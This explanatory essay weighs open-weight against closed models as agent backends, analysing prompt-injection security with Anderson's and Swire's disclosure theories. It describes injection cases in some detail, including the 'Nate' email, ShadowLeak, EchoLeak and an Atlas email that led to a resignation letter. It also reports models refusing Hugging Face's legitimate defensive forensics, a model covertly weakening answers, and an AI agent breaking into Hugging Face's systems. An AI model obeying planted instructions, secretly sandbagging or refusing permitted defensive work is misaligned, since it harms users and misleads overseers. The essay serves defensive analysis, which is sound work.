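# Open-Weight and Closed Models as Agent Backends: Which Will Be More Secure in the Long Run?

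## What an agent's backend model is and what publishing its weights changes

An AI agent is a program that carries out actions specified in a language model's output, such as sending an email, editing a file or querying a database. The model that chooses each next step is the agent's backend model, which some papers call the backbone. It is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer produced by training on text. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download, run and alter the model, and it counts as open-weight whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. A closed model's developer keeps the weights on its own servers, or with a licensed host, and sells access through an interface. The operator, meaning the person or organisation that deploys an agent and answers for it, has to choose between an open-weight and a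 closed model, and the choice affects who can attack, study and repair the agent.

### The agent loop and a hostile email

Most agents fit the definition in *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025). At each step, the model receives a context containing the operator's standing instructions, the conversation so far and descriptions of the available tools. It returns text, a tool call (a structured request to run a function), or both. Ordinary software carries out the tool call, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, until a stopping condition ends the run. The model keeps nothing between calls, so whatever it needs from earlier steps has to be in the context, which grows during the run. A coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, according to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.

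*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) simulated an assistant that handles a company's email and has one tool, which sends messages. In a public contest, 839 participants tried to attack it. At the easiest level, the user asks for a summary of the two latest emails, one of which comes from the attacker. The software puts the request, the instructions and both emails into the context. The model should return a summary. If the attack works, it instead returns a tool call with the recipient and wording that the attacker wanted, the software sends the message, and the loop continues. One email that worked was a chatty note that a real colleague might have written. "Nate" said his boss was yelling at him, asked for a confirmation to be sent to a certain address right away, and offered pizza and beer in return. At the hardest level, contestants had to make the assistant find a profit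 forecast in a different email and send it out.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places hostile instructions in material that an agent reads. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls the result agent hijacking. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes it as a new form of an old problem, in which a system does not clearly separate its own trusted instructions from outside data.

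The standard defence against SQL injection does not work against prompt injection. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix in advance what is command and what is data, so that the database engine can never run the data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that a language model has no such separation. The model computes the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, which includes both the operator's instructions and Nate's note. An operator can put the email between markers and add a warning to ignore any orders inside it, which helps somewhat. But the markers and the warning are more text, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language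 Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) says such devices "do not create a hard security boundary". David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that anyone will ever eliminate the weakness as parameterised queries eliminated SQL injection.

Bazinska and colleagues similarly class these weaknesses as "insecure features rather than bugs to be patched", because an assistant is useful for following instructions in ordinary language, and whether an instruction is legitimate depends on the situation. Under their formal definition, an attacker exploits the model when text inserted into the context changes the output. Taken literally, this is too broad, since any new email changes a summary of the inbox. Their benchmark instead measures how close the output comes to the attacker's goal.

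It may be possible to build a better boundary between instructions and data into the model. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) trained models with the internal representation of every data token rotated, which gives the model a signal separate from the wording. The models resisted injection better on benchmarks, though they were not immune. This kind of experiment requires access to the weights, so customers of a closed model have to rely on its developer to try something similar.

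### Three adversaries

The outsider who plants text, like whoever wrote Nate's note, never touches the model and may not know which one the assistant uses. The second adversary, a supplier or someone who has broken into the supply chain, can tamper with the model file before the operator runs it and leave a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only on a trigger. The assistant might summarise email correctly for months, then start forwarding it when a message contains a particular phrase. The third adversary is the user who misuses a model, for instance to write phishing emails.

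Public argument about open weights has mostly concerned people who use a model to do harm. In *Don't Forget the Lessons of Open Source Software*, written when they worked on open-source security at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Cable and Black separate the harms a model's deployer wants from those the deployer is trying to prevent, and say that the second class deserves equal attention. Agent security belongs to the second class, because the operator is defending the agent against outsiders and the supplier. Misuse affects the agent's security only indirectly, when a freely available model makes outsiders more dangerous.

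### What each party can do

Anyone who holds a model's weights has white-box access, meaning they can compute and observe everything inside the model. A customer of a closed model has black-box access and sees only inputs and outputs. The table compares an open-weight model run on the operator's own machines with a closed model served by its developer.

| | Open-weight model | Closed model |
| --- | --- | --- |
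| Inspect | Anyone can, attackers included | Only the developer can look inside |
| Modify | Anyone can change a copy, for example by fine-tuning (further training on new data) | The developer can; customers can only within the limits it sets |
| Freeze a version | The operator can keep the same file indefinitely | The developer decides how long a version stays available |
| Monitor use | The operator sees its own traffic; the developer sees none | The developer can watch traffic and ban accounts |
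| Update | The developer publishes a new file, and each operator has to install it | The developer changes the model or its filters on its own servers |
| Withdraw | Nobody can recall the copies | The developer can switch the model off |

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes most of this trade-off. Private hosting keeps data away from the model's provider and gives the operator a base model that no provider can change or deprecate. In exchange, the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor use, improve safeguards as weaknesses emerge, and withdraw the model. AISI focuses mainly on misuse, but the same trade-off applies to the email assistant. If attackers learn a style of email that reliably fools its backend, the developer of a closed model can respond for every customer, while the developer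 of an open one can only publish better weights and hope that people install them. However, an operator with its own copy of the weights is safe from unwelcome changes, which may reach a closed model's customers overnight.

The distinction between open-weight and closed backends is less clear in practice. Many operators rent an open-weight model from a hosting company, which can monitor and filter its own customers' traffic but not anyone else's. A model can also start closed and become open-weight. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, began selling access to its Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November, so the model was closed for twelve days. A closed backend also usually comes with its developer's filters, whereas an operator who downloads a model's weights has to supply any filters itself.

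When the provider does the monitoring, the customer can also miss attacks. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a demonstrated attack on OpenAI's Deep Research agent. An email contained hidden instructions for the agent to collect data from the inbox and send it to the attacker's web address. The request came from the provider's servers, so the victim's browser and company monitoring could show no trace of it. This limitation comes from running the whole agent on someone else's servers, which closed models encourage but do not require.

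### Why a weights file is not source code

The record of open-source software, good or bad, does not automatically carry over to open-weight models, even though people often call them "open source", because the two differ in what a reader can learn from them. Programmers write source code, and other programmers can read it. If the build is reproducible, a second party can also compile the reviewed code and confirm that the result is bit-for-bit identical to the program people download.

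A weights file contains billions of numbers, and any learned behaviour, such as forwarding mail when a certain phrase appears, is spread across them. Nobody can tell from reading the numbers what data went into training, whether someone poisoned that data, or how the model will react to a new email. A person with the file can run the model on as many inputs as the budget allows and examine its internals while it runs. This is a real advantage over a black box, but the tests cover only the inputs that someone thought to try. If the developer has kept the training data and process private, an outsider also cannot rebuild the file to check it. Cable and Black conclude that users of such a model can modify it but have only a limited ability to understand, verify or mitigate its vulnerabilities.

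CISA has since applied this distinction in its advice to US federal agencies. Its July 2026 guide calls open-source software "no more or less risky than other software" (quoted in CyberScoop's *CISA issues recommendations to federal agencies on open-source software security*) and adds that agencies can at least assess the code directly instead of relying on a vendor's assurances. The guide recommends a different approach for "open source" AI because the licences do not require enough transparency. Where the training data and process are unavailable, agencies should treat the model as proprietary software with incomplete provenance and apply stricter risk management, according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026). That seems right when the adversary is the supplier, but a closed model is no easier to verify, since the customer cannot examine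 even its weights.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

A flaw is a weakness in a system that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working method of using a flaw, and a patch is a change that removes it. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the system's maker has a fix (the maker has had zero days to prepare one). An n-day is a flaw that has been public for some number of days, often with a patch available, and attackers can still use it against anyone who has not installed the patch. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately to whoever can fix it and publishes after an agreed delay.

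The email assistant has a real counterpart that went through these stages. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak a user's data without the user clicking anything. *EchoLeak* (2025) reconstructs the exploit, which got past Microsoft's injection filter and its removal of suspicious links, then sent the data out through a Microsoft web domain that Copilot's security rules allowed. Aim Labs reported it privately, Microsoft fixed its hosted service, and the public advisory followed on 11 June 2025. Microsoft knew of no attack on customers. The vocabulary fits this case well because much of the exploit ran through ordinary software, but it fits the model itself less well. Six months later, David C wrote that current language models enforce no boundary between instructions and data. A "patch" for that weakness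 means retraining the model or adding another filter, and either one only lowers the odds of a successful attack.

Two intervals matter when comparing open and closed systems. The patch lag is the time between a flaw becoming known and a fix running on the deployed system. The patch gap is the last part of that lag, from the fix's publication to its arrival on users' systems. An attacker can study a published fix to find the flaw it corrects. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, had the open-weight model GLM 5.3 do this with fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet shipped. It produced working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. This kind of misuse matters for the operator's security because the software around an agent has patch gaps too.

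### How close the two kinds are, and why operators pick open ones

Open-weight models are months behind closed ones, not years, so the choice between them matters. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight scores on a general capability index. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and the leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. An operator who would rather not trust a Chinese supplier therefore gives up roughly three more months. On a different index, the research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in early 2026. The lag is longer in hacking skill. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it at six to seven months, and AISI's tests found four to seven months, down from six to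 ten through most of 2025.

Price is one reason to accept the lag. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model went on sale at half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and scored 55 to Opus's 58 on another general index. AISI estimated that one long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 to run on two closed Claude models, $46 on the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. Private hosting suits confidential email, and sorting email is the kind of repetitive business task for which *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) forecasts growing use of open models. Developers have their own motives for publishing weights. Moonshot ran out of computing capacity and had to stop taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) suggests that publishing weights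 lets a model spread on other companies' machines.

### What "more secure in the long run" means

A backend is more secure in the long run if agents built on it suffer fewer successful attacks per unit of use over years of service. The backend that is safer at release may not be safer over that period. In an invented example, two email assistants each handle a million messages a year. The first suffers 10 successful attacks in its first year, 30 in its second and 80 in its third, as attackers learn the weaknesses of a model that never changes. The second suffers 30, then 20, then 10, as its developer responds. Over the three years, the first averages 40 successful attacks per million messages and the second 20, although the first had only a third as many in the first year. The pattern could as easily reverse if an update reopened an old weakness.

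Dividing by use keeps a popular model from looking bad just because more people run it. Popularity still matters because it attracts attackers, and the count includes all their attempts. Attack tests measure only one part of this, the attack success rate. That is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, and it depends on which attacks the testers tried. The harm from each success also varies. One set of five tasks that CAISI gave to hijacked agents ranged from sending an innocuous email to mailing out the five largest files in a user's cloud drive, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom.

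## The case for open backends and the case for closed ones

Much of the public case for each kind of model dates from one week in July 2026, when the US government was debating how to respond to Chinese open-weight models and the companies with the most at stake published their positions. The open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026) appeared on 24 July and urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". NVIDIA's copy lists the 25 original signatories, including Meta, IBM, Mozilla and Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Microsoft coordinated the letter, and 235 companies had signed it by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, did not sign. On 27 July it published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

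The signatories wanted to prevent restrictions, and Amodei was mainly worried about authoritarian governments and people misusing models. Neither was writing about which backend an operator should choose, but they disagree about who can find, fix and contain a model's weaknesses, and that matters for an email assistant too.

### The case for open backends

The letter's security argument is an analogy with open-source software. The signatories argue that if anyone can download a model, many independent teams can find and fix its vulnerabilities. The Linux Foundation, which hosts large open-source projects, put this more strongly in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026): "Transparency has repeatedly proven more secure than obscurity." The signatories wrote more cautiously that open-source software showed transparency "can be" more secure, and that AI safety "may"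 depend on letting more people test and strengthen models.

If a university group notices that chatty notes like Nate's work unusually well on one open-weight model, it can run thousands of variants on its own machines without asking anyone, examine what happens inside the model, and train and publish a copy that resists the trick. An operator with a good security team could do the same without waiting for the developer. If the model were closed, the group could only test its variants through the interface and report the result to the developer, who would decide whether to act.

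Cable and Black made a narrower version of this argument in their 2024 CISA statement. They suggested that a developer could train a model on public data, or in a way that others can verify, so that outsiders could be more confident that it contains no backdoors. They compared this to how transparency strengthens open-source software. The 2026 letter drops the condition about training and relies on published weights alone, which lack much of what makes source code reviewable.

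Cable and Black also drew on the long debate over whether to publish hacking tools that help both attackers and defenders. They wrote that most security professionals now think publishing these tools helps defenders more, partly because many attackers would get them anyway. The signatories reason the same way about models, arguing that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models to detect and rehearse the attacks.

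A second advantage is that an operator who holds the file can test exactly the model it will run. This can be hard with a closed model such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. Classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests) checked each prompt before it reached Fable 5. If a classifier flagged a prompt in one of Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that outside evaluators using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had to search the logs to learn which model they had tested, because the app recorded the switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer.

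Anthropic hid another of Fable 5's limits from users. When asked about cutting-edge AI development, the model could give a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page safety document and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After a day of angry reaction, the company apologised and said it would make the limit visible, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nobody showed that the hidden limit made any agent easier to hijack, but it shows that a provider can change how its model behaves on a chosen class of requests without the customer being able to tell. An operator's security tests from last month may therefore not apply to the model it is using now.

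Providers can also withdraw a model. On 12 June, three days after the release, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for every customer. The US government had ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, over a reported way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the order as 5:21 p.m. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Customers got the model back on 1 July.

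Nobody can hijack an agent while an outage has stopped it, but the danger comes when the operator hurriedly swaps in another model and keeps the instructions and filters it tuned for the old one. An operator with its own copy of an open-weight model would not have been forced to do this. A government could still forbid businesses to use the model, and Amodei's statement mentions reports that US officials were considering such a ban on Chinese models. But the operator's copy would keep working while it planned a replacement.

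The signatories' last point is that closed models can be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. ShadowLeak, in which OpenAI's own servers sent out the stolen data, is a good example of the first problem, because the victim's monitoring could not detect it. The second is more an argument for using a variety of models than for openness. If most email assistants used the same model, a malicious email that worked against one would work against nearly all of them, whether the model was closed or open-weight.

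### The Hugging Face incident

The open side's favourite example comes from the same month. On 16 July Hugging Face announced, in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. Its staff used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. They first tried leading closed models through commercial interfaces. The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack material, and the providers' guardrails (the training and filters that make a model refuse some requests) blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. With AI, the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the attacker's data or the credentials it mentioned left the company.

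Hugging Face did not at first say which closed models had refused. Its longer report of 27 July, as Forlini (2026) noted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, named them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work". By then OpenAI (2026) had announced that the intruder was a combination of its own models, which it had been testing internally with reduced refusals. The attacking agent therefore used closed models with weakened guardrails, while the closed models that refused the defenders had theirs at full strength.

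Some advocates have claimed more. The Linux Foundation wrote that Hugging Face could analyse the attack and repair the damage "only because of their access to open models". Hugging Face's disclosure does not go that far, and outside forensic specialists were also working on the case. Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, wrote in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (Ng, 2026) that the incident was a clear example of open models making cyber defence easier. That seems fair for this one task. The practical lesson Hugging Face drew was to have a capable model tested and ready on your own machines before an incident. It added that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

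OpenAI responded by admitting Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for cyber defenders and inviting others to apply. Such access is the closed side's remedy for refusals. It may work well for companies that join early, but companies that apply only after discovering a break-in have a harder time.

For someone choosing a backend, the incident is good evidence that a closed model can refuse its operator's legitimate work when the operator most needs it. It doesn't show which model is easier to hijack, because nobody involved tested whether GLM-5.2 or Claude is more likely to obey a hostile email.

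### The case for closed backends

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives the fullest account of how central control could protect agents. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. To find the agent's weaknesses, OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, to train a language model to attack it. The attacking model drafts a hostile instruction and sends it to a simulator, which returns a full record of how the agent would reason and act in response. The attacking model uses this record to revise the draft, and can repeat the process several times before choosing a final version.

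One resulting attack planted an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the planted email, followed its instructions and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent's model against such attacks, strengthened the safeguards around it, and rolled the new model out to all Atlas users.

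Two parts of this process depend on the model being closed. First, OpenAI's attacking model learns from reasoning records that the company does not show to outsiders, and the company says this gives it an "asymmetric advantage" over them. If OpenAI published the weights, any attacker with enough computing power could run the same search. Second, OpenAI looks for attacks across all its users and can feed the techniques it finds back into training. The operator of a single email assistant sees only the attacks that reach its own mailboxes, so it may not learn of a new technique until an attack succeeds.

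OpenAI published no success rates from before and after the update, so its post explains the method without showing how much safer Atlas became. OpenAI also concedes that prompt injection "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Google's security team takes the same view of the assistant in its office software. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) says this is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". This concession helps the case for closed models. If no model will ever be immune, long-run security depends heavily on how quickly someone notices and responds to each new attack, and a single owner who sees all the traffic ought to be quick.

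Fable 5 shows that a closed model can be fixed quickly, as well as withdrawn. The government's order came after Amazon researchers reported a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and it was in place for all users when the model returned 19 days after the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Within two weeks of its return, Fable was refusing to help Hugging Face. It is unknown whether the new classifier contributed to this, but strict filters tend to block legitimate requests from defenders.

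That classifier guards against users who misuse the model, but a developer could deliver a filter against hostile emails in the same way, without customers having to install anything. Such fixes rely on monitoring, however. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attacks on its safeguards, and an operator with confidential mail may not accept that.

Nobody disputes the closed side's remaining advantage, which is that a developer can still add protections to a model or withdraw it after release. The letter's signatories concede that "once released, the weights are beyond the original developer's control", and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote much the same about its open-weight gpt-oss models, saying that it could neither add protections nor revoke access once they were out. An open-weight version that turns out to be easy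 to hijack may therefore stay in use for years on machines whose owners never learn of the problem. But the power to retire a weak closed model everywhere can also cut customers off, as happened overnight with Fable 5.

In his statement, Amodei also says that open-weight models "potentially" carry a higher risk because guardrails are hard to apply to them, their use is hard to monitor and nobody can withdraw them. He does not want them banned, and he calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agrees with the letter that open weights widen access, help competition for some uses and give customers more control. But he disagrees that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and he thinks the opposite is at least as likely. He would require all sufficiently capable models, open and closed,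 to undergo safety tests before release.

Amodei is answering a somewhat stronger claim than the signatories made, since they never wrote "necessarily". His main example also has little to do with email assistants. He fears that capable models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence against it would take years.

Amodei's point about guardrails is weaker when the person running the model is the one who needs protecting. The operator of an email assistant has good reason to keep safeguards that a phisher would remove, and Cable and Black concluded that protection is easier in such cases. Amodei's objection still applies in part, because each operator has to build, monitor and update those safeguards itself, and many will do it badly.

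Open models may still help outsiders attack agents. Even Nathan Lambert, a prominent advocate of open models, admitted in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he was "nervous" about his view that the world could cope with an open-weight model that is very good at hacking (Lambert, 2026).

### What each side sells

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* observed that how a company makes money helps to predict its position. Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which were preparing to go public, sell access to closed models, and limits on open models would hold back their cheaper competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has suggested that closer scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the largest firms. Amodei acknowledges that bans would shield American AI companies from competition, but says this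 "has never been my goal".

The open side has just as much money at stake. NVIDIA sells the chips that models run on, so it gains from every new model that needs them. Hugging Face's platform depends on people publishing models. Many of the smaller signatories build products on models and would like cheap ones. Microsoft, Amazon and Google are harder to place because all three signed the letter but also offer Claude through their cloud services.

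OpenAI's public position shifted within days. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two companies were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed the letter the following weekend. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) pointed out that this left Anthropic alone in defending a business model that all three depend on. OpenAI's two positions are not strictly contradictory, since it publishes some open-weight models and had already told Axios that China's progress was "not an argument against openness".

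An operator can't tell from any of this who is right. The most reliable statements here are probably those that go against the speaker's interest. The letter's signatories admit that nobody can recall published weights. OpenAI admits it does not expect to solve prompt injection, and Hugging Face defended guardrails on closed models days after they had got in its way. On 27 July, NVIDIA launched an alliance to promote open security tools, yet NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* says security depends on the whole agent, including its permissions and logs, and "not just on whether model weights are open or closed". Some people go further and think openness itself hardly matters.

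### Where the two sides disagree about the facts

Much of the dispute comes down to five questions that evidence can at least partly answer.

- Does public scrutiny remove flaws? The open side assumes that when more people can examine a model, they will fix more of what is wrong with it. But someone can find a flaw and tell nobody, or report it to a developer who does nothing. Open-source software has decades of records on this.
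- Do fixes reach the agents that need them? OpenAI can replace the model behind every Atlas user's agent, while a better open-weight file protects only the operators who install it. Those operators can also make their own repairs without waiting, so it matters how many of them really do.
- How much do attackers gain from white-box access? OpenAI treats its private view of its own models as a lead over outsiders, and publishing the weights would give much of that lead away. If attackers do almost as well through an ordinary interface, or if attacks developed on open models also work on closed ones, secrecy is worth much less.
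- What does fine-tuning do to security? The letter's signatories count the freedom to adapt a model as a benefit, and an operator could use it to train in more resistance to hostile emails. OpenAI warned that attackers could use the same freedom to remove gpt-oss's refusals. There is also a risk of accidents, if an operator who only wants better mail sorting ends up with a model that is easier to hijack.
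- Is the model the right place for protection at all? An email assistant that cannot send anything to a new address without the user's approval is much less dangerous when someone fools its backend. If controls like this stop most of the harm, an operator can worry less about which model it picks.

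## The case that openness itself makes little difference

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge University, argued with a proof that opening a system helps attackers and defenders equally, so in the long run it makes no difference to security. He was writing about software such as Linux and Windows. *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (2005) revised the proof and added a long list of ways the real world might differ. That list matters more for an email assistant than the proof does, though the proof explains what belongs on it.

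### Why the advantages cancel

Suppose testers try random inputs on a large program and fix each flaw as soon as they find it. A flaw that turns up once in 100 hours on average has a 37% chance of surviving the first 100 hours of testing and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. So testing removes the common flaws first, and after t hours most of the remaining flaws are ones that turn up less than once in t hours.

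After t hours of testing, testers are still finding flaws at some rate E. Each fix lowers the rate, so it was at least E the whole time, and the testers must have found at least E × t flaws. They can't have found more than the N flaws the program started with, so E is at most N/t. Anderson goes further and argues that in a large system E stays close to K/t for a very long time, where the constant K depends on how good the code was at the start. This requires flaws to vary widely in how long they take to find, with roughly as many taking 1,000 hours as 100. If all flaws were equally easy to find, testing would remove them much faster. Under K/t, halving E requires doubling the total testing time, which fits the slow improvement engineers saw in IBM's mainframe software in the 1980s.

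Suppose that hiding the source code makes every flaw five times harder to find, for defenders and attackers alike. Let K be 1 and let the defenders test for 10,000 hours. With open source, an attacker then needs about 10,000 hours to find a flaw. With closed source, the same testing is only as effective as 2,000 hours with the code, so an attacker who could read the code would need about 2,000 hours. Without the code, the attacker needs five times as long, which is again about 10,000 hours. In general, if hiding the code makes flaws λ times harder to find, the less effective testing raises the failure rate from K/t to λK/t, and the attacker's slower search divides it by λ, which returns it to K/t.

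One objection is that a company's own staff can read its code, so only outsiders are handicapped. Anderson replied that this advantage soon disappears. A few dozen employees might test a product with the source, but tens of thousands of users then test it without the source, and their combined effort is much greater even if λ is 100. This reply is weaker for AI agents, because OpenAI can run as many automated attacks on Atlas as it is willing to pay for, using reasoning records that no outsider sees. Outside testers may never catch up.

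### Anderson's exceptions

The proof assumes a large number of independent flaws, testers who find them at random, and an immediate fix for each one. Anderson acknowledged that these conditions are often false and wrote that he had "not proved that open and closed systems are always equivalent". He compared his result to the economic theorem that every well-behaved auction raises the same revenue in ideal conditions. In practice, because of small differences in the rules for selling mobile phone spectrum, some governments raised huge sums and others very little. The theorem is useful because auction designers can use it to identify which conditions to worry about.

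Several of Anderson's exceptions concern how vendors fix flaws. On average, IBM repaired a mainframe flaw the eighth time someone reported it. Anderson's team gave another company nine months' notice of a flaw, and the company spent all nine months arguing about which department was to blame. When he revised the paper, most network attacks used flaws that were already public and had patches, so delays in installing patches may have mattered more than anything in the formula.

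Code quality and testing can differ too. Programmers who know that strangers will read their code may write it more carefully, which lowers K. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users as Linux, so by the simple formula it should have been 10 to 20 times as reliable. But both had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, and Anderson guessed that Linux made up the difference through better code and more effective testing. This inference is rough, since reported vulnerabilities are a poor measure of reliability, but it shows how an open system could be more reliable than a closed one.

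Two more exceptions apply particularly well to language models. The first is a system with a vast number of rare flaws. If it has a million flaws that each take about a billion hours to find, an attacker will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will find about a thousand, and so has roughly a one in a thousand chance of having fixed the one the attacker uses. The second is a system whose flaws are correlated. Banks protected cash machine PINs with specialised processors whose design few outsiders had looked at in some 20 years. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more and the technology became largely ineffective, so the earlier lack of published attacks had been weak evidence that it was secure.

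### Adding unequal gains and imperfect repair

With a small extension, Anderson's formula covers the dispute about open weights. The extension is not his, and the numbers below are invented.

Suppose that opening a system makes attackers a times faster at finding flaws and defenders d times faster. Let f be the probability that a defender's discovery leads to the flaw's removal from the systems people are running, with f_o for the open system and f_c for the closed one. If defenders put t hours into the closed system, their work removes as many flaws as f_c × t hours with perfect repair, and attackers then find flaws at a rate of K/(f_c t). On the open system, the same t hours leave a rate of K/(d f_o t), and attackers search a times faster, which gives aK/(d f_o t). Dividing the open rate by the closed rate gives

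(a/d) × (f_c/f_o).

If opening the weights makes both attackers and defenders ten times faster at finding flaws, a/d is 1 and Anderson's symmetry seems to hold. But suppose the closed developer gets 90% of fixes onto running agents, while only 30% of discoveries about the open model lead to a fix that operators install. The ratio of successful attacks on the open backend to those on the closed one is then 0.9/0.3, or 3. It falls to 1 if enough outsiders join the search to raise d to 30. If d stays at 10 but attackers become only twice as fast, the ratio falls to 0.6 and the open backend is safer. However, if the developer already had the weights and does nearly all the defensive searching, publishing them barely helps the defence. With d at 1, a at 10 and equal repair, the ratio is 10.

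Different evidence bears on each quantity:

| Quantity | Question that bears on it |
| --- | --- |
| a | How much faster do attackers work with the weights than through an interface, and do attacks found on open models work on closed ones anyway? |
| d | Does public scrutiny find flaws that the developer would have missed? |
| f_o and f_c | How quickly do developers produce fixes, can a fix reach a model that people have already downloaded, and do operators install it? |
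| K | How easily can attackers fool current models, and does an operator's fine-tuning make its copy better or worse? |

The ratio is calculated using the same K for both systems, so a better-trained model of either kind would change it. Controls outside the model reduce the number of attacks that do harm, but they don't change the ratio if they stop the same share of attacks on both kinds of backend.

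### Swire's account of when secrecy works

In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), the law professor Peter Swire explains why computer experts distrust secrecy when armies depend on it. Hiding a defence helps most when attackers can try only once, learn little from trying, and can't tell each other what they learned. A pit covered in leaves, for example, works well on the first intruder. It works badly on the second if the first survives or his friends hear the crash, and not at all once everyone has been told where it is.

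Most software fails all three tests. A hacker can buy a copy of a popular program, attack it thousands of times at home and post the results. The email assistant is much the same, because sending one more email costs almost nothing and a trick like Nate's note is easy to share.

But access still matters. In *Security & Obscurity* (2004), a mailing-list exchange, Dave Aitel objected that an attacker can run any program as often as needed. Swire answered that this isn't always true of a program running on someone else's system. The same distinction applies to models. An attacker with an open-weight model can test emails in private until one works, and send only that one. An attacker can often test emails against a closed model too, by buying an account, but the developer may notice the attempts and ban the account. The attacker also can't be sure that the targeted assistant uses the same filters.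 Secrecy about how a model works therefore helps the defender somewhat, though less than it would help an army.

Swire argued that even if code should be open, it can make sense to keep surveillance secret, because an intruder who walks past a hidden camera learns nothing about it. An operator can keep its monitoring secret with either kind of backend, by publishing nothing about the filters and alerts around the model. Swire also suggested shipping software in many subtly different versions, so that an attack on one copy might not work on another. An operator that privately fine-tunes an open-weight model gets some of this protection if attacks on the original don't carry over to the altered copy.

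All of this is hard to quantify. In *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends blog, 2004), Adam Shostack pointed out that defenders who underestimate how much attackers learn will make bad decisions, and Swire agreed that the amount is often hard to estimate. AI makes estimating it harder still. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2026) notes that today's mass attacks on a given target tend to either all fail or all succeed, and he models attackers that instead vary each attempt and learn from the results.

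Swire's last condition is whether anyone can repair the flaw. His finished 2004 article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, compares how much a disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders, which it does mainly by leading to repairs. If defenders have already patched everything they can and one weakness remains, openness helps attackers learn about it but doesn't improve security. Swire gave the example of periods when the best codebreakers could read anything the best codemakers sent.

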